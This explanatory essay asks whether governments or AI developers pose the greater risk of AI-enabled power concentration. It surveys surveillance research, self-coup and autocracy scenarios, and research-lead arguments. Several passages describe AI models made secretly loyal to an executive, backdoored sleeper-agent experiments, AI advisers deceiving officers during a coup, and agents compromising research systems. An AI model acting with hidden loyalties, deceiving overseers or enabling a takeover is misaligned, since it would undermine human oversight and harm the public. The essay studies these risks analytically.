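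The economists first tested whether unrest leads to purchases. When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. Something else might explain both, for example if fast-growing cities have more protests and also buy more technology. So they repeated the test using only the unrest they could predict from local weather combined with unrest elsewhere in China that day. The effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

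The economists then tested whether the technology worked by measuring whether weather that usually makes unrest more likely had a smaller effect where the police already had more AI. Simply comparing places with more and less AI would have been misleading, because officials who expect trouble buy more of it. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger reduced the effect of the weather by about a quarter, so weather that would have led to four extra incidents led to about three. This estimate is fairly imprecise. A similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced the effect by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the police technology itself was responsible.

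The results are also relevant to whether AI ends the need for cooperation. A year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

Government demand also strengthened the suppliers. Within two years of its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a typical firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. This weakens the objection that governments lack skill, because they can fund an industry to write the software they cannot write well themselves.

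Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and their evidence comes from facial recognition in the 2010s. Modern AI systems can also read messages and interpret conversations, so the effects today could be much larger, but nobody has measured them in the same way.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues later collected data on 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years when they had unrest, but their imports of other advanced technologies did not follow this pattern. Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging about 18 deals per country compared with 8.5 for the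 others. Autocracies and weak democracies imported a lot of it only relative to how little other advanced technology they imported.

Purchases from China also coincided with a decline in democratic institutions in these countries. In a commentary for the Taipei Times (2024), the economists said they think governments seeking more control buy surveillance technology and weaken elections at the same time. They do not think the AI caused the decline. They found no such decline in mature democracies that bought Chinese systems. This supports the view that the buyer's intentions matter more than the technology, at least for AI on sale before 2022.

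### Six systems and a global index

China now uses AI at several stages of repression. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party’s AI*, found that AI does much of the country's online censorship, and that the government is encouraging courts to use it to recommend judgments and sentences. But after reviewing more than 100 job advertisements for censors, they concluded that companies still need people for political and cultural judgement, although they expect better AI to reduce this need. The report comes from an Australian security think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments. Both have reasons to emphasise the danger from China, but much of the evidence comes from Chinese procurement documents and companies' own advertisements.

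Sania and colleagues looked for similar practices in democracies. They compared systems from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, following each from its first proposal to its current use.

| System | Where and for what | A main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | Number-plate cameras in over 6,000 US cities | Police often give vague reasons for searches |
| Live facial recognition vans | Finding suspects in Britain | Officers have wide discretion |
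| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | More false alarms about non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Very brief human checks |
| IJOP | Identifying supposed threats in Xinjiang | Everyday behaviour counts as suspicious |
| Sfera | Face payments on the Moscow metro | Police use it to find protesters |

The harms vary widely. By 2022, police in Moscow had used Sfera to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested some past protesters before public holidays, when no protest had started. The Israeli military says that analysts check whether Lavender's targets meet the requirements of international law, but journalists reported that some checks took only 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested SlimmeCheck for bias and abandoned it.

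Sania and colleagues conclude that a country's type of government does not fully explain whether its AI systems have features that enable authoritarian practices. That seems right, but it does not mean democracies and autocracies are equally dangerous. They looked for features that make abuse easier and left features that might prevent it for later work. They also chose systems with enough public information in English. Officials formally dismantled only one of the six systems, and it was in a democracy, which may be significant.

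*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers many more countries in much less depth. It reports credible evidence that governments in 35 of 135 countries (about 26%) had used AI in ways that pose an unacceptable risk to human rights, the rule of law or democracy. The data cover November 2023 to September 2025. The list includes China, Belarus and Myanmar, but also Canada, Germany, Japan and Uruguay.

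Either a discriminatory welfare system or an AI weapon can put a country on the list, so the figure does not mean that 35 governments are building police states. Reporting is also uneven, because abuses are easier to find in a country with a free press than in one that imprisons journalists. The Canadian and British governments helped pay for the index, and both countries are on the list, so the researchers do not seem to have spared their funders. But they did not assess how AI companies behave, so the index can show that government misuse is widespread, but not that governments misuse AI more than companies do.

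Even the worst of these systems does not give a government irreversible control. In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, residents protested against Covid lockdowns despite living under some of the heaviest surveillance in the world. Protests spread to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and within two weeks the government dropped most of its restrictions. It had other reasons to do so, including economic damage and the virus's rapid spread. Police also used phone data to find people who had attended, but AI had not made public anger irrelevant.

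### Rulers who want to stay

Mila Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), found that about a third of the presidents who had reached their term limit since 2000 tried to stay in office longer. They usually tried to change the constitution or get a court to reinterpret it, which let them appear to act legally.

Most of those presidents led countries with little advanced AI, so leaders of the two main AI powers are more relevant examples. China removed its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, which allowed Xi Jinping to take a third term. In the United States, Donald Trump pressed state officials and his vice-president to overturn the result of the 2020 election, and they refused. Given these examples, it is hard to assume that whoever controls a leading AI power will want to leave office on time. But wanting another term is different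 from wanting to rule forever, and the examples don't show that either leader would seek unlimited power.

### An autocracy that overtakes the democracies

An autocracy could use AI to dominate the world in five steps:

1. It builds, buys or steals AI systems better than those of the democracies.
2. Its leaders gain reliable control of these systems, including the ones that private companies built.
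3. They automate enough of the army, police and civil service that neither crowds nor rivals inside the regime can remove them.
4. They use their lead to develop weapons and cyberattacks that other countries cannot resist.
5. They make other governments submit, and use AI to prevent a later revolt.

The first step is uncertain. In January 2026 Amodei described China as second only to the United States in AI and the country most likely to overtake it, but several years behind in making advanced chips in large numbers. In an intelligence explosion, whoever is ahead at the start may become very hard to catch. Amodei therefore wants democracies to stop selling chips, chip-making tools and data centres to China. But by the same reasoning, if China remains behind, it is more likely to be dominated by another country than to dominate others.

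An autocracy could probably take control of private companies more easily than a democracy could, as Ma's experience suggests. However, control by the ruling party would not necessarily mean control by a few people, since the Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members and its leader depends on many of them. Extreme power concentration would require the leader, or a small group around him, to become secure against the rest of the party. An app that monitors officials may therefore be more important than its role in repressing ordinary people suggests.

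An autocracy could take the third step without completing the first. Its population would have no comparable AI, so even the second-best systems in the world might be enough to make the regime impossible to overthrow. Amodei warns that several great powers could balance one another abroad while each repressed its own people. Domestic repression is the most plausible part of the autocracy route because it requires better surveillance, reliable machines and leaders willing to use them, but not victory over a foreign army.

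World domination would be much harder, mainly because of nuclear weapons. Amodei thinks AI might find a way around them, for example by locating submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons or attacking the satellites that detect launches. But an attacker would need to be extremely confident that this had worked. One American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles, most with several warheads, so missing even one submarine could be catastrophic. Amodei accepts that deterrence might still work, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

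*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that autocracy describes how a government treats its own people, and does not make it aggressive abroad. On this view, Americans should ask which countries threaten others, whatever their form of government. This is a good objection to assuming that a Chinese lead in AI would end in world conquest. It is weaker against the worry about power concentration, because permanent rule over 1.4 billion people by a few leaders would be an extreme concentration of power even if they never attacked another country. A regime's foreign policy might also change once it no longer feared its rivals.

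### An elected leader who stages a self-coup

The second route begins in a democracy, with decisions that most people might find reasonable. A newly elected president appoints loyalists to run the main ministries, as the law allows. To save money, the civil service replaces many of its clerks with AI systems that combine tax, health and immigration records. After a terrorist attack, the police get access to those records and to live facial recognition. The army buys autonomous drones because rival countries have them.

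Each decision removes people who might have refused to take part in a coup, though none of the decisions is itself a coup. The president's allies then gain control over whose orders these systems follow. After losing an election, the president declares an emergency and orders the police to arrest opposition leaders and the drones to surround the legislature. The supreme court rules that this is illegal, but the police and army systems do not comply. Over the following months, the president uses the combined records to find critics, cut off their benefits and investigate their taxes.

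South Korea shows how human refusals can stop a similar plan. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Enough legislators got inside to hold a vote, and all 190 present voted to end martial law, which Yoon lifted about six hours after declaring it. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag legislators out and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April.

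Obedient drones could have kept the legislators out, but they would not have solved Yoon's other problems. He had prepared badly, his own party's leader opposed the declaration, and thousands of people quickly gathered outside. An automated army makes a self-coup easier, but the leader would still have to run the country afterward. That would be easier the more of the civil service AI had replaced.

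Democracies have elections, courts and legislatures to prevent this, which can work well against systems the public knows about. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using a welfare-fraud system called SyRI because it violated the right to privacy. But a court can't easily review a system that it doesn't know exists. Adams and colleagues found that only 18% of countries had rules requiring governments to disclose the algorithms they use, and only 28 countries had set up independent oversight bodies to implement their AI policies. Private data can also help officials avoid legal limits. Sania and colleagues report that informal data-sharing between Flock Safety's customers and the police has given US federal agencies a way around state laws.

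Courts and legislatures could prevent a self-coup fairly easily while the army still consists mainly of people, but they may not see the need. By the time the danger is obvious, they might depend on the AI systems they want to control.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes several ways to act early. The United States would ban domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police, and stop agencies from getting around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk. Autonomous weapons would have to respond to court orders and legislation, and judges or a legal panel might have a switch to turn them off. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's own.

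The switch is the most interesting of these ideas, because courts normally rely on the executive to enforce their rulings. A judge who could disable the drones could enforce a ruling without the president's cooperation. But the switch only helps if it still works after the president's staff have had physical access to the drones for years. A legislature would also have to pass the law before a president wanted to break it, and the president's party might control the legislature.

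An autocracy is more likely to use AI to entrench itself at home, while a successful self-coup in the United States might give its leader a better chance of dominating the world. Autocratic leaders have already weakened or removed many of the checks on their power, and China's government has used AI for repression, though so far it has had fewer advanced chips than the United States. A US president would face much stronger courts, state governments and opposition parties, but would lead the country with the best AI.

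### How Amodei ranks the dangers

In his January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party above the democracies as a risk for AI-enabled concentration of power, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He wants democracies to have military AI because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. But he also fears that tools needing very few operators could bypass the safeguards that keep armies from turning on their own people.

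Whether China or the United States should come first depends on how much weight one gives to intentions relative to capability. Amodei gives a lot of weight to China's record of repression. Someone who thinks having the best AI will decide the outcome might put the United States first, particularly if they doubt its courts and elections will keep working.

Amodei runs one of the AI companies that the ranking puts last, and he has other interests in the answer. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so limits on chip sales to China would help it. The Decoder notes that Anthropic has a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for US immigration authorities. It also notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Quartz describes Amodei as giving his warning "from a podium built out of venture capital".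 But Amodei also warns in the essay that Anthropic's own government customers could misuse AI, and the company later fought the Pentagon over limits on military use.

These interests are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong. The evidence about Xinjiang comes from other people, and companies do lack armies. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) considered Amodei's essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

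The June essay is more even-handed about companies. Amodei does not rank the actors there, and argues that AI will become too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He cites the East India Company as a company that took on some features of a state. He still devotes much more space to limits on government surveillance and weapons than to the internal control of AI companies. For the companies, he mainly recommends more separation of powers, like that provided by Anthropic's independent trust. Elsewhere in the essay, he proposes letting the government block the release of dangerous models. That would restrain developers but give the government more power over them, so Amodei wants to limit it to four specific risks and protect it from political favouritism.

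### The libertarian version

Libertarians give a more general reason to fear governments, which applies to elected ones as much as to the Chinese Communist Party. The economist Murray Rothbard argued in *Anatomy of the State* (1974) that the state differs from every other organisation because it gets its income by force. A company has to offer something customers want, and customers can usually go elsewhere. On this view, all governments work by coercion, whoever runs them. Mises Wire's article on AI and the state belongs to this tradition. Its publisher, the Mises Institute, exists to promote free markets and opposes most government activity, so the article's conclusion is unsurprising.

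In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that governments grow by taking on new powers during wars and depressions and giving up only some of them afterwards. AI could fit this pattern well. Sania and colleagues found that a security crisis had helped to motivate three of the six systems they studied (the IJOP, Lavender and Flock Safety's cameras). A government that took control of AI companies during an emergency might be slow to give up that control.

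The two versions lead to different policies. Amodei wants governments to test and sometimes block powerful models, while libertarians usually expect those powers to protect large companies from competitors and make the state more dangerous. The libertarian warning about emergency powers is useful even to people who reject the rest of the theory. But the claim that companies must please their customers is much weaker if one developer gets so far ahead that customers have no real alternative, or if that developer can defend itself without the state's help.

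A deeper problem for the libertarian version is that people also need states for protection. Governments enforce contracts and stop private armies from forming. During the Second World War, Jews whose states had collapsed were often in greater danger than those whose states survived. A government too weak to threaten its citizens might also be too weak to stop a developer or a foreign army from threatening them. Ukraine has relied heavily on drones to resist Russia's invasion. Its government could in principle use more autonomous versions against its own people, but giving up drones would leave Ukrainians much more exposed to Russian ones.

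## The case that AI developers are the main source

No AI developer has an army, so anyone who thinks developers are the greater danger has to explain how a company could come to defy a state that does have one. In the June 2026 essay *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra explains it by a lead in research. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems take over most AI research, which makes progress much faster.
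2. A company that is a few months ahead when this happens soon has far more capable AI than anyone else.
3. It can keep its best systems to itself, or decide who gets them.
4. Everyone else, including the army and the police, comes to rely on its AI for protection, because nothing weaker works.
5. The company can then defy its government.

Cotra compares the fourth step to policing, where officers need cars to catch criminals who have cars. If AI can find flaws in software faster than people can fix them, only AI will be able to fix them fast enough. And if one company's AI is far better than all the rest, the government may only be able to defend itself against that AI by using copies of it.

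The company could exploit this by selling the government systems that secretly obey the chief executive, which would be like having a government run by foreign double agents. Or it could sell nothing and use its AI to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

### How three months could become thirty

Suppose two companies progress at the same pace, and one is three months ahead. The leader's AI then becomes good enough to take over research, which makes the company's progress ten times faster. The follower needs another three months to reach the same point. In that time, the leader makes progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, so the capability gap becomes ten times larger even though the follower is still three months behind.

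Once the follower automates its own research, it also moves ten times faster, so the gap stops growing, but it doesn't shrink unless the leader slows down. If the leader reaches twenty times the old pace over the next three months while the follower stays at ten, the gap grows to sixty months.

Whether a thirty-month lead is enough to overpower a state depends on when it occurs. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that GPT-4 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person five minutes, and that GPT-5 could do the same for tasks that take a little over two hours. Despite this large improvement, nobody could have used GPT-5 to conquer a country that had only GPT-4. The lead would have to include the point at which AI becomes able to design new weapons, run factories or break into military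 networks. Cotra expects the lead to include that point because it would matter most around the time AI matches human researchers, when superhuman AI might be close.

The calculation also requires progress as a whole to become ten times faster, which is much harder than making researchers ten times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how large the difference might be:

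- A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on methods that get more out of that computing power. If AI improves only the methods, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Better methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If these matter about equally, researchers have to work four times as fast for methods to improve twice as fast, and nine times as fast for methods to improve three times as fast.
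- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a further boost to keep up the new pace.

Cotra concludes that doubling the pace of overall progress might take researchers who work about ten times as fast, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. If researchers worked that fast, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the old pace, rather than the thirty it would be worth if overall progress also sped up tenfold.

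On the same assumptions, making overall progress ten times faster would be extremely demanding. If computing power kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve roughly 15 to 19 times as fast, and researchers would have to work some 200 to 360 times as fast, or faster still as good ideas became harder to find. This may still be possible. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of AI workers, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. But if AI researchers had to share the same computers for their experiments, their output would not grow in proportion to their number.

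Some bottlenecks might be stricter still. Kwa, writing about Anthropic's research, points out that faster coding helps only up to a limit if other work is a strict bottleneck. For example, if researchers spend half their time coding and half on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would only double their output.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but it could hire the leader's staff, train on its models' answers, steal its files, or save time just by knowing that some approach works. If it picked up a third of the leader's advances during those three months, the gap would be twenty months instead of thirty. AI companies evidently worry about this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, in order to remove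 "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A leader that kept its best models to itself would also be harder to copy, because rivals couldn't train on those models' answers.

### How much AI is speeding up research now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how the company's coding agents contribute to its research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents finished, without human help, an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

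Researchers chose to hand over these tasks, so the tasks may well be easier to automate than the rest of the work. An earlier report from September with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives a better idea of what people still do. By mid-August, the agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday a person did. But high-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and computing power may also become a more important limit.

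METR's study of Anthropic measured progress more directly. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main evidence was an index combining many test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

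The estimate is quite fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests and falling to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. METR also based its conclusions partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't check them properly.

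OpenAI's data give another reason to doubt that AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, Grendel1209 (2026) notes that OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of coding tools by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments each researcher ran had almost levelled off. We would expect this if computing power for experiments were the bottleneck. The evidence isn't conclusive, because researchers might be using AI to choose better experiments instead of running more. But OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, Grendel1209 would expect a similar effect at OpenAI.

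AI is already speeding up AI research, perhaps by a factor of two at one leading company, though this is far short of a factor of ten. The worry is mostly about what happens if faster research produces AI that speeds up research even more. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a year.

### How close the leaders are and what they hold back

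Cotra thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and calls ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable. This makes it hard to say which company would be ahead at the crucial moment. But the argument requires a lead of only a few months, so how close the companies are doesn't make a decisive lead unlikely.

Outsiders might not notice if one company pulled ahead, because they mostly compare models they can use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when they include the company's unreleased models.

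Mythos is also the best-known example of a strong model that a company withheld from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released a model of the same class to everyone, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI required its own researchers to run it in more secure environments. It has since released a version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public.

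Both companies had good reasons for these restrictions, and neither kept the public waiting for years. Competition probably shortened the wait, since a company that sells nothing new loses customers to rivals. A company thirty months ahead would face much less pressure to sell its best model, because its second-best would still be better than any rival's. It could also keep citing security as its reason for withholding the best one, and might be right to do so.

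Even when a company releases its best model, it can use it on a much larger scale than its customers can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's heaviest users run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. A government department could afford that for a few people, but it would have to buy the computing power, possibly from the same company.

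### Three risk factors for AI-enabled coups

A company with a large lead would have excellent AI, but it would still need a way to turn that AI into power over people. In their April 2025 report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways advanced AI makes a coup easier.

The leader of an institution, such as a president or chief executive, could replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Most people would want these systems to obey the law as well, but leaders have some legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify when a system should refuse their orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but managers object that this would make it less productive. Without those limits, the AI will follow an order to make the next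 model secretly loyal to someone if no law forbids it.

**Secret loyalty.** If an AI system were secretly loyal to someone, Forethought thinks that person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. The executive could instruct an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal, without telling another person. Those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which would eventually run military systems.

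**Exclusive access.** A few people could gain sole use of AI that is better than any human expert at designing weapons, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. This might happen if only one company had such AI and its executives restricted access to it, citing security or productivity.

Exclusive access to the best AI makes the other two risks worse. An executive with the best AI for research could hide a system's loyalty to them so well that nobody else could detect it, and a president with the best AI for strategy could find ways to get loyal systems into the army.

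Secret loyalties are the most speculative of the three. Forethought distinguishes them from simple backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a few rare inputs. A secretly loyal model would have to pursue someone's interests flexibly in situations nobody had foreseen. In 2025 Forethought believed that inserting such a loyalty into a prominent model would take so much technical work that other staff would notice. Automated research could remove that obstacle.

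Experiments show that a developer can train hidden behaviour into a model that others may fail to remove or detect. Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. In a later experiment, they gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could not inspect the model's internal workings or training data, failed. Government inspectors with only an ordinary customer's access would be in much the same position.

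The three factors help different actors. Personal loyalty helps a head of state most, because the state's institutions include an army. Secret loyalty helps developers, because they train the models. Exclusive access would go to whoever controls the leading project. That is currently a company but could become a government agency. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the biggest risks, but does not rank them.

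A developer could use these advantages to get armed force in several ways. It could wait until the army was using models secretly loyal to the developer, or it could hack the army's AI systems. If one company's AI had designed most of the army's weapons in a hurry, they might share the same flaws, which would make hacking thousands of them at once more plausible. The developer might not need to control all of them, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way. Both routes depend on the army automating first. A company that built its own weapons would not have to wait for that, but it would need factories.

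### Outgrowing the rest of the economy

A company might get those factories simply by making money. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company's AI takes over its research, then other office work, and then physical work done by robots. Investors and customers give the company trillions of dollars, which it spends on factories and general-purpose robots. The government eventually tries to break it up as a monopoly. Up to this point, the company has mostly done what successful companies normally do. The chief executive then orders the robots to build a swarm of tiny drones, uses them to disable key military and government officials, and declares himself acting head of state.

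How worrying this is depends mainly on speed. Suppose a company accounted for 1% of world output, which no company does today. If it grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, it would take about twenty years to match the rest of the world combined, and governments would have plenty of time to react. If it doubled every year instead, it would take about seven years, but factories, mines and power stations would have to expand at roughly the same rate, and people would notice.

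An AI company probably could not outgrow everyone else just by selling AI, because its customers would use it to increase their own output. To outgrow them, the company would have to charge them most of what they gained, or keep its AI and make cars, medicines and houses itself. Forethought cites an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At the lower cost, a company that owned millions of robots could compete in almost any industry.

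Even if a company produced half of the world's output, a government could still tax its profits or seize its factories. To prevent this, the company would have to resist by force, as in Forethought's scenario, or make sure that the government did not want to act. It could try to influence the government by funding candidates, buying media companies, or offering jobs to officials. AI could also help it find legal loopholes and work out which voters to target.

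In 1695 Parliament investigated bribes that the English East India Company had paid to keep its charter, and sent the company's governor to the Tower of London. Three years later Parliament allowed a rival company to take over much of the trade, but the two merged in 1709 and the combined company had a monopoly again. Political influence helped the company survive for a long time but did not put it above Parliament. An AI company that depended on influence would similarly have to keep winning over new politicians after every election.

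### Can a government stop its own companies?

The obvious objection is that a company would have to overcome its own government while the government was still much stronger. nonplus relies heavily on this objection in attributing most of the danger to heads of government. A large AI data centre can use a gigawatt of electricity, about as much as a nuclear reactor produces, so a company can't hide one. Officials could cut off the power, seize the computers or arrest the executives without understanding how the model works.

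Companies also disclose a lot about their work. According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in its early November filing for a stock-market listing that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. A company planning to overthrow the state would be unlikely to ask for more regulation, although its leaders could later change their minds or be replaced.

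An American developer that tried to defy the US government today would almost certainly lose. The main disagreement is whether the government would act while it could still stop the company.

A government might not understand the situation in time. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's private version was less certain, with a central estimate just below two, and called an overall speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one important indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the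 company's early warning threshold.

METR published that conclusion on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it referred to. This delay is tolerable at the current pace of progress. If progress were ten times faster, models would advance as much during the same delay as they now do in more than three years.

A government could investigate Anthropic more thoroughly than METR, which had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there and no legal power to demand anything. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. But more access would not remove all the uncertainty, because even METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the redacted evidence disagreed about how to interpret it or were unsure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to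 measure.

Officials could act without an exact measurement, based on a suspicion or a tip from one of the company's employees. But a tip is less likely once AI has replaced most of the employees. And closing a major company over a mistaken suspicion would be very costly, so officials would be tempted to wait for better evidence.

A government would find it even harder to act against the company if it relied on the company's AI. If hospitals, banks and air defences ran on that AI, cutting the power to its data centres would shut them down too. Nothing like this has happened yet. The Pentagon could risk its dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons partly because other companies sold comparable models. A rival model three months behind at today's pace of progress is a good substitute, but one thirty months behind might be useless against a serious cyberattack. So the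 government's ability to switch suppliers, like the rest of the argument, depends on how large the leader's advantage becomes.

Milder measures might achieve less than officials expected. When OpenAI tightened the rules for Astra in August, the computing power used for one type of Astra training fell by 59% over the next week. But researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. If a government banned work on only the most dangerous model, the company might similarly move its computers to slightly different work. Stopping all training is possible, at least when the company cooperates. In July, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

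The company could also persuade officials to leave it alone. Even without superhuman AI, it could argue that China would overtake the United States if the company had to stop, that millions of jobs depended on it, or that only its systems could protect the country from hackers. Some of these claims might be true. Officials who asked the company's own AI whether to restrict the company would be taking advice from an interested party. Forethought imagines a more extreme version, in which most of an army's officers use the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled it could have every copy tell its officer at the same moment that a coup had already succeeded. Since officers mostly want to be on the winning side, enough of them might believe this and go along with the coup for it to succeed.

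An American company that overcame its own government would also face foreign governments, some of which have nuclear weapons. They might see a private takeover of the United States as a threat to themselves and try to stop it. But they would have even less access to the company's data centres and staff than the American government had, and might learn of the danger later.

The threat from developers depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. If the pace only doubles, a government that pays attention should have time to inspect a company, build up alternative suppliers and cut off its electricity if necessary. If the pace increases tenfold and the leading company keeps its best models to itself, the government could lose control by hesitating for a few months. But officials who realised in time how powerful the company's AI was might prefer to take it over instead of switching it off.

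## Companies and governments that depend on each other

A government that took over a leading developer would have both an army and the best AI. If a few people then used them to rule, it would be hard to say whether the danger had come from the government or the company. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to describing relations between states and AI firms as a fight that only one side can win. A state can weaken a company with fines or strengthen it with subsidies, and a company can weaken a state by evading its rules or strengthen it by selling it surveillance systems. Several of these can happen at once. For example, Beraja and colleagues found that police contracts for facial recognition in China helped the police suppress unrest and helped the suppliers develop new products.

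Companies and governments can gain power together at everyone else's expense, so the choice between them is partly a false one. It still matters which of them is in charge. Courts and voters might be able to stop a president who controls a developer, but if the developer secretly controls the president, voting the president out may achieve nothing.

### Command, capture and alliance

A government commands a company when it can make the company do things the company would rather refuse. The government can nationalise the company, compel it with legal orders backed by penalties, or pressure it through procurement by threatening to change what it buys and from whom.

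A company captures a government when officials keep their jobs and legal powers but regularly decide as the company wants. Companies have long tried to achieve this by lobbying. Dependence can also lead to capture, because officials avoid upsetting a supplier they can't do without. AI adds a third means, because a company can influence which options officials consider if they use its models to draft policies and predict their effects.

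In an alliance, a head of government and an AI developer help each other gain power that neither could get alone. The leader has soldiers and legal authority, and the developer has AI that could replace soldiers who might refuse orders. The alliance also removes two checks on power, since the developer could otherwise refuse to build an army that obeys one person, and the leader could otherwise shut down a developer that was becoming too strong.

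Partners in such a plot would have reason to distrust each other. The developer could make the drones secretly loyal to itself, and the president could seize the company as soon as the drones worked. This distrust might stop some alliances from forming, though coup plotters have always faced the same problem and have sometimes succeeded anyway.

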